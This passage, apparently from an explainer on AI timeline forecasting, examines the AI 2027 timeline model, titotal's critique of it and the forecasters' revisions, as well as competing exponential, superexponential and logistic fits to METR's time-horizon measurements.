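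With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would already be enough.

The 9% is also uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about four times. If capability rose by 15 index points over the relevant period, a fourfold gain would be about 9% per point, but a gain of 1.4 to 2 times would be only 2–5% per point. All these figures are workers' own impressions, and they may describe coding better than research as a whole.

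Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to estimate the effect from the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. This requires knowing the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same model, for which they take a range from earlier work. With those values, a 9% gain per point would mean that 30–60% of research spending goes to running AI models, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that this share is still low. Either the 9% is too high, or companies have been spending much less on running AI models for research than would pay off, or the earlier work is out of date.

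These calculations also treat capability as one quantity, which again raises the question of whether AI ability is unified. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version with two abilities, a narrow one that improves algorithms and a broad one that produces goods and services. The loop needs only the narrow ability, so progress in optimising code could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy, at least until the gains spread to work that is harder to check.

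Research may divide in the same way. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each accounting for half of the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but further progress on the cheaper process can save at most another 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process.

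### Leaving a factor out is also an assumption

All three families of models combine measurements with numbers that their makers had to choose.

| | Bio Anchors | Compute-driven model | Research-feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Past prices of computing | Time horizons and estimates of past compute | Staff numbers, chip supply, capability scores |
| Fitted | Trends in prices and algorithms | How much the horizon lengthens with compute | The ratio of λ to β; how capability rises with compute |
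| Judged | Which anchor to use, future budgets, what counts as transformative | Future spending, and that only compute improves algorithms | How much AI helps research, how well it replaces compute, and that one number describes ability |

Modellers can rarely remove everything in the bottom row and keep to the data, because a model that leaves out a factor still implies something about it. A trend line against the calendar has no term for compute, so it implies either that compute will keep growing as before or that its growth doesn't matter. It also has no term for AI research, so it implies that any help from AI will keep building up as it did in the past. These are judgements too, and they are easier to overlook because no number represents them.

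In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky each criticised the other's approach for what it left out. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model of machine workers omitted faster thinking, and compared such omissions to financial models in which nobody could ask what would happen if house prices fell. Hanson replied that his model used a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers and their hours, training and speed, and that a model tracking only speed would implicitly hold the others constant.

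The argument justifies including a factor, but not any particular value for it. If a modeller believes that AI will speed up research but can't say by how much, it is a mistake to leave the speed-up out, or to pick one convenient number and report the resulting date as a finding. Each number set by judgement gives the modeller more freedom to reach a date that already seemed right. That is part of the complaint against AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 with its own timeline model.

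Some errors in numbers set by judgement matter more than others. Doubling the threshold, as in the toy forecast, adds a fixed delay, but an error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts. A doubling time that is 20% too long makes a two-year forecast about five months late and a 20-year forecast four years late. Sensitivity tests are therefore most useful for judgements that affect growth rates, such as those about future spending or the strength of the research loop. Whitfill and colleagues ran such tests by adding human researchers and letting their line bend, and only the bend made much difference.

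*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. The report, which language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends that people outside the AI companies challenge the models' main assumptions, publish how the results change when the inputs do, and compare the predictions with events as they happen.

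## The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model

AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, has had the kind of outside examination that the RAND report recommends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025 with several supporting studies, including a timeline model. Two months later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, compared the model's written description with its code and with past data. The forecasters conceded some points, rejected others, and later built a new model.

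### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, which it defines as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

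AI 2027's first timeline model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Each input has a central value and a range, and a program runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing values at random from those ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, at 80% reliability | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
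| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement, after weighing several METR trends |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Judgement |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months | 4 months | Past price falls, adjusted |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | Judgement |
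| How much a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic research | 8.5-fold | 5.5-fold | Judgement |

They gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time and 10% to one that lengthens. All horizons are in working time.

Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough, and he multiplied that by 20 to get his seemingly extreme threshold of ten years. He did this because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects, and because the people METR timed were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later objected to very long thresholds, arguing that a programmer might do only ten years of uninterrupted coding in a career. That objection is weaker if most of the threshold is a correction for easy tests, but the size of the correction is then a guess. Lifland's own range for the threshold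 ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The last input is how much AI speeds up AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of this progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, algorithmic research starts at 1.1 times its unaided speed and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Overall progress is then (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times its unaided speed. The program applies this speed-up in every run, so even the runs with a "constant" doubling time are superexponential.

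### Why the starting point hardly matters

If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

As on the superexponential curve in the toy forecast, all the doublings finish within a fixed time, which is 10D. Ten take about 6.5D and twenty about 8.8D, compared with 10D and 20D when the doubling time is constant. With D at 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, and the horizon t months after the start is

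H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the formula divides by zero. When titotal entered the year 2030, the answer was a complex number.

Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about 16 doublings. The table leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the adjustments for cost and internal models.

| | Doublings | Months, constant doubling time | Months, shrinking doubling time |
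|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's threshold | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| Lifland's threshold | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| A threshold 13 times higher still | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| Lifland's threshold, starting from 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 | 45 |

The last row copies an experiment that titotal credits to a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs don't use the shrinking curve.

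In an appendix he added in May 2025, Lifland replied that the inputs are linked. He thinks the case for shrinking doublings is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon a lot should also lower the chance that doublings shrink. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't address the threshold, on which the two forecasters differed by a factor of about 80. That disagreement shifts the forecast by 28 months if doublings are constant and by eight if they shrink.

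The rate of shrinkage matters far more. Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 51 months if each is 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each is 15% shorter. Yet the April version fixed the rate at 10% in every superexponential run. In May, Lifland replaced the fixed rate with a range, which moved his median by only a month, presumably because faster and slower rates roughly cancelled out.

### The case for shrinking doublings

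titotal's main complaint was that nothing much supported this curve. One of the original arguments was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. A recent acceleration is compatible with many curves, however. Training models to act as agents might have moved progress to a faster constant rate, or given it a single boost that would soon run out.

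The forecasters also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that this meant progress had been slower than the release dates suggest, not faster. Suppose a company releases two models 12 months apart, the first seven months after its initial training ended and the second one month after. Their initial training therefore ended 18 months apart. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

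That left two claims about long tasks. The first is that going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon requires fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. AI 2027 puts the week-to-year step at about half the difficulty of the hour-to-week step. This agrees with the 10% rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. titotal doubted the premise, because a language model can learn from far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the claim more fully, arguing that long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, and that an AI that has learned to do this for one long task should be able to do it for others.

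The second claim is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which only superexponential growth could reach with finite compute. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in a footnote but doubted it. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, so an AI could beat everyone at hundred-year tasks and still fail most of them. By December, the AI Futures Project had put the argument first. It now defined an infinite horizon as the ability to do every task that people can do, reliably and at a reasonable speed and cost. It also wrote that Lifland's original 45% had been too low.

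Even if both claims are right, they describe where the curve ends up and don't give the date when it starts to bend. Horizons could double at a constant rate until they reach a year and shrink their doubling time only after that. Lifland's May version allowed for this. It gave a 25% chance that doublings were already shrinking and about a 90% chance that they would at some point. titotal found this odder than the original, because a recent speed-up can't be evidence for a bend that hasn't started. The delayed bend does suit Lifland's argument better, but existing measurements can't test it. (The next section takes up whether the measured doublings are shrinking.)

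The curve also becomes hard to believe at very long horizons. With the central values, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI research. It isn't clear how developers could achieve that in five weeks. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland was still discussing when horizons become infinite.

### Running the model backwards

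A model of steady change should give sensible results for the past as well as the future, so titotal ran the AI 2027 model back to 2022. It implied that help from AI made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of this speed-up was 3–30%. With the speed-up included, the central superexponential curve also did not match METR's earlier horizon measurements, and the "exponential" curve matched them only loosely.

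A coding error caused much of the trouble. The speed of algorithmic research was meant to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 times its unaided speed, with the part above 1 growing exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole number, so halfway to the superhuman coder it put research at 3.06 times its unaided speed rather than 1.87. In the distant past, the faulty formula approaches zero, when it should approach 1, meaning no help from AI. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that correcting the error changes the median date by about nine months.

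The AI Futures Project reports that, with the error fixed, the research speed-up looks much more plausible when run backwards. The superexponential curve also fits past horizons much better, while the exponential one fits worse. The group admits that this was luck, since it had not checked the model against the past before publishing. Even so, the forecasters had seen the same METR data when they chose the doubling time. They warn against relying too heavily on the test, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

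### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

Lifland puts more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on the five tasks used in the timeline model. Lifland and Jurkovic counted a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours, as saturation. They then listed what an AI at that level would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap.

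| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

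The totals are rough because the medians of lopsided ranges don't add up exactly. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose forecasters contributed to the study. Its *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* endorses the method and calls it clever, but the company's median from the model was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. All three used the same method and data, so the five-year spread comes from their judgements.

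The RE-Bench step drew titotal's sharpest criticism. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic curve to past scores and found that it reached 1.5 in 2026. They had to assume a ceiling for the curve, which they set at about 2.0. They wrote that moving it by 0.25 either way made little difference, but a ceiling of 1.4 would mean that no AI ever reached 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out barely above the existing scores, a result titotal didn't believe either. The designers of RE-Bench estimated the highest attainable scores at 1.67 on average, which makes such a low ceiling implausible but doesn't particularly support 2.0.

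Each forecaster entered a range of dates for saturation, which the simulation used instead of the fitted curve. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026, while the fit had given early 2026 to early 2027. titotal at first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the description, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that readers would think the benchmark data determined the result. The AI Futures Project later agreed that it had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts badly.

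The group's members also publicly circulated a graph of time horizons as AI 2027's prediction, though no run of the model had produced it. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. After titotal raised the matter, Lifland compared the graph with real runs and agreed that it did not represent them.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a separate critique, objects more broadly to this kind of forecast, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply on the same page accepts this risk but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover such gaps. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it and FutureSearch nearly 15, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide between the two estimates.

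### Six stories from the same points

To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20% each time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's central values, with shrinking doublings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
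| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in a three-parameter fit to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Some of these accounts leave out data points that don't fit, which has to be justified. But titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to the full record, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches only a few months by then.

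The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited its own blog. titotal thought that 11 measurements were too few to justify a model with six or more adjustable parameters, and that METR was right to stop at a plain exponential. In a later disclaimer, however, Lifland and Jurkovic argue that intuitive judgement is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also object that a plain exponential leaves out AI's contribution to research, which they consider too important to ignore.

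Both positions are reasonable, but the second has a drawback. If the data can't rule out either a date in 2026 or no date at all, the model's output mostly sets out its makers' beliefs in an orderly form. How much to trust it then depends largely on how accurate their earlier beliefs turned out to be.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thanked titotal for a detailed and fair-minded critique, and said that publishing a wrong answer at length is a good way to attract such criticism. He objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title, which he thought served to lower the forecast's standing. Others answered that AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a publicity campaign to raise that standing. Mowshowitz also wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median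 to 2028 since publication. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he had moved it before publication but too late to rewrite the story.

The larger disagreement is over when people should base decisions on a model. titotal had seen people base life choices on AI 2027, and argued that a model needs strong theory or a good match with data before anyone relies on it for such choices. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland gives the example of a student considering law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. A student who refuses to think about AI timelines in effect assumes they are long. He argues that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

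How much a rough model helps depends on the decision. Fixing the known problems lowered the first model's estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A student who would skip law school if that chance were above 10% would skip it under either estimate. If the student's threshold were 40%, however, they would have skipped it only because of the model's faults.

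The group also compares its work to the war games armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The comparison suits the story better than the timeline model, because officers can learn from a war game how a conflict might unfold without learning when it will start.

Instead of forecasting, titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and don't end in disaster if they are based on a mistake. The AI Futures Project agreed, but pointed out that the advice is hard to apply without numbers. Giving AGI equal odds of arriving in each of the next thousand years would be extreme uncertainty, and so would giving some weight to AI executives who expect it soon, yet these views call for different plans. A comment under *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the version of the reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests making the advice precise by considering a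 set of probability distributions and choosing the plan whose worst result across the set is least bad. The commenter still sided with the forecasters, because a model can narrow the set. But narrowing it is safe only if the model's ranges are wide enough, and titotal thought that even AI 2027's ranges were much too narrow.

### The later model and its medians

Lifland's May 2025 revision had already moved the first model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months, and making shorter successive doublings more likely as the horizon grows added another five. Lifland credits these changes to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting the coding error that titotal's critique exposed then added nine months, which brought the median to November 2029. Together, the revisions roughly doubled the wait from April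 2025 to the median date, from 28 months to 55. The group paid each critic $500.

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which measures progress in effective compute and uses time horizons to estimate how much an "automated coder" would need. A leading AI company reaches this new milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Dates for it aren't strictly comparable with those for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes a model's output from what a forecaster believes after adjusting for everything else, because readers had also confused the two.

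| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | RE-Bench model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| May 2025 | First model, revised | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| May 2025 | RE-Bench model, revised | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
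| December 2025 | First model, with the error fixed | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Before the 2026 updates | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Before the 2026 updates | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| First update of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| First update of 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo's revised date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's comes from a news summary by AI Productivity (2026). The summary lists the switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon test as one reason for the change. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Lifland's median had moved by about a year and a half in one quarter, which is small compared with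 the 80% range he gave in April 2025, from 2026 to beyond 2050.

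## Which curve fits the measured trend

AI 2027 and the critics of its first timeline model all used METR's time horizons but disagreed about which curve to fit to them. Each point on METR's chart is an estimate from a statistical model, and part of the disagreement comes from that model's assumptions.

### From test runs to a trend line

METR first measures how long its tasks take people by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The current set has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

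An AI then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the same function as in Epoch AI's index. For each AI, the fit estimates h and β. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

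Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force horizons to rise steadily.

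A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AIs usually finish several times faster. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) tries to correct the misreading that an AI with this horizon can work alone for two hours.

### One break or shrinking doublings?

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about 207 days. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set and recalculated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR calculated them:

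| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. (METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top row of the last column combines old and new scores.)

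Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes any line through them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But doubling times also get shorter in later windows on the original tasks.

That pattern looks like superexponential growth, but a single increase in the growth rate would also produce it. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months after that. A trend line fitted to data from 2019 onward would include a lot of the slow growth, a line from 2023 onward would include less, and a line from 2024 onward would include none. The estimated doubling time would therefore fall with each later start date.

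If the trend broke only once, the doubling time should have stayed about the same after 2024, while on a superexponential curve it should have kept getting shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 60 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) had 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had 719. These figures imply a doubling time of 89 days between the first two models and 104 days between the last two, so growth seems to have slowed slightly. However, METR later corrected an error, which lowered recent horizons by as much as a fifth, and the figure for GPT-5 predates the correction. If GPT-5's horizon is also a fifth lower, at 171 minutes, the doubling times become 109 and 88 days, and growth seems to have sped up. Three measurements are too few to decide between the two explanations when a correction of this size reverses the result.

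Fitting a curve to the full record doesn't settle the question either. Korenblit, a data science student, added a trend with one break to a reanalysis of METR's data. The break came in early 2024, and the trend fit only slightly better than a straight line, a result Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

Epoch AI's index also covers this period, with many more benchmarks. Epoch AI compared seven shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that accelerate smoothly. It chose between the straight line and the broken one using a score that penalises extra parameters. The break falls around April 2024, and the best score on the index rose about 90% faster afterwards, at roughly 15 points a year.

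The index agrees well with METR's record. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the index implies a doubling about every seven and a half months before the break and every four months after it. The comparison is not fully independent, because the 5-point rule comes from models that have both an index score and a horizon.

The date of the break is also evidence about its cause. AI 2027's argument for shrinking doublings rests partly on AI speeding up AI research, but AI gave little such help in 2024. In a forum comment, Popst doubts that any researcher gained much speed before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, about 18 months after the break. He suggests that the break came from companies starting to scale up newer and more expensive training methods from a very low base. If so, the acceleration would end once those methods took up a large share of the budget, and we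 could infer little from the break about whether growth will accelerate again.

### A possible second break

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

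Here the timing does fit feedback from AI research, because the change came after coding agents became useful. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

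The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress can accelerate at Anthropic without accelerating at the frontier. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that much of the company's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best public score, whoever held it, had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, no faster than the rate it had reported after the first break. The public record therefore supports one break so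 far, and Anthropic's internal record suggests a second. Further breaks, each steeper than the last, would be hard to tell from a superexponential curve.

### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, found that a logistic curve fitted METR's own data very closely and had already passed its inflection point, after which growth in hours per year slows. METR has long rejected a logistic curve, arguing that the growth of horizons shows no sign of slowing and that, until it does, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

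They used 15 models that had led the field at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection came out at 6 June 2025. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between curve and data, was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots, the typical miss was about 5 minutes for one and 18 minutes for the other.

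That comparison was uneven, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the logistic curve by minimising squared errors in raw time, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of time. Scoring both in raw time therefore gives the logistic curve an advantage. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, compared with two for the exponential.

The choice of scale determines how much each model affects the fit. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5 minutes, and 160 minutes for one whose horizon is 173 minutes. In raw time, the misses are 5 and 13 minutes, so the second adds almost seven times as much squared error as the first. In logarithms, the first miss is a whole doubling and the second about a ninth of one, so the first adds about 80 times as much. Fitting in raw time therefore favours a curve that follows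 the last few models, while fitting in logarithms favours one that is roughly right in every era.

In a rough reconstruction, the logistic curve underestimates GPT-4's time horizon. On the original task set, METR measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve should be at around 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. A curve with that ceiling that also passes near Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under half a minute, but METR measured over 5 minutes. This gap adds almost nothing to the fitting error in raw time, but on a logarithmic scale it is an error of several doublings.

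A logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon. Its interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a miss of 18 minutes is well within the uncertainty, and a curve that fits the newest models to within 5 minutes is mostly fitting noise. The interval for GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, so a curve that puts its horizon at a few seconds is plainly wrong.

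### Later models against the curve

The logistic curve predicted that the best models' horizons would not get much beyond three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, although its interval extended down to 1 hour 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the expanded set.

That score is sensitive to METR's methods, which *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) examines. Until early March, the fitting program included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes already includes the correction.

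With the standard curve, better performance on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fit shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, which raises the horizon, and there are few long tasks to constrain the fit.

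The table compares several ways to estimate the horizon of Opus 4.6. The last column shows the doubling time each estimate implies since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that model's 60-minute horizon is correct.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main figure | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Corrected for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
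| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

The private tasks are those that METR has not published. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's result much more than other models' results, almost entirely because it did very well on a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The correction for human times is a rough extrapolation.

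The logistic curve failed its test because every version exceeds the curve's ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is above that ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was about 4 hours, which exceeds the curve's ceiling for 50% reliability.

The slow exponential also fit poorly. A doubling time of 207 days, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicts about three hours for February 2026, and all four estimates in the table imply faster growth. The measurements are therefore much better evidence of an acceleration since the 2025 paper than of any exact doubling time.

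The curve's failure refutes the claim that growth peaked in June 2025, but horizons could still level off one day. A new logistic curve fitted to the longer record would have a higher ceiling and a later inflection. Ge and colleagues wanted mainly to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and called their work an alternative rather than a rebuttal. That point still holds, because two curves fitted the same 15 models and the one with the smaller error on its chosen scale was wrong within months.

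### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second, more elaborate model, which the failure of the simple curve leaves standing. It treats an AI's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b and r are logistic curves over time, and r applies only to reasoning models. On this account, base models improved rapidly and then began to level off, just as reasoning took over and kept the total rising. The fit puts the inflection for base models at 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model, and the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

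This model fits worse than the simple curve, with a mean squared error of 204. Replacing both S-curves with exponentials raised the error to 2,875, and Ge and colleagues take this as support for levelling off. But they fitted these versions to the chance of success on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons in raw time, so the scores are again hard to compare.

They also proved a theorem about several logistic technologies multiplied together, with their inflection points evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology levels off, and finally stops growing. With three equal technologies, the growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. So in this simplified version the doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's got shorter after 2024. The fitted model can still match that speed-up because reasoning switches on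 suddenly with the first reasoning models, which allows one jump in the pace.

Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattened after that. Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above both curves, so the published numbers were too low, but this does not test the plateau, which was forecast to start later. Very few reliable time horizons from after July 2026 are available to test it. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in October counts against a general plateau, though it comes from an index rather than time horizons.

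Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if no new breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. If horizons keep rising, a defender of the theory can explain the missing plateau by saying that such a breakthrough must have occurred. A definition of what counts as one, set in advance, would make the model easier to test.

### A flat stretch on the difficulty scale

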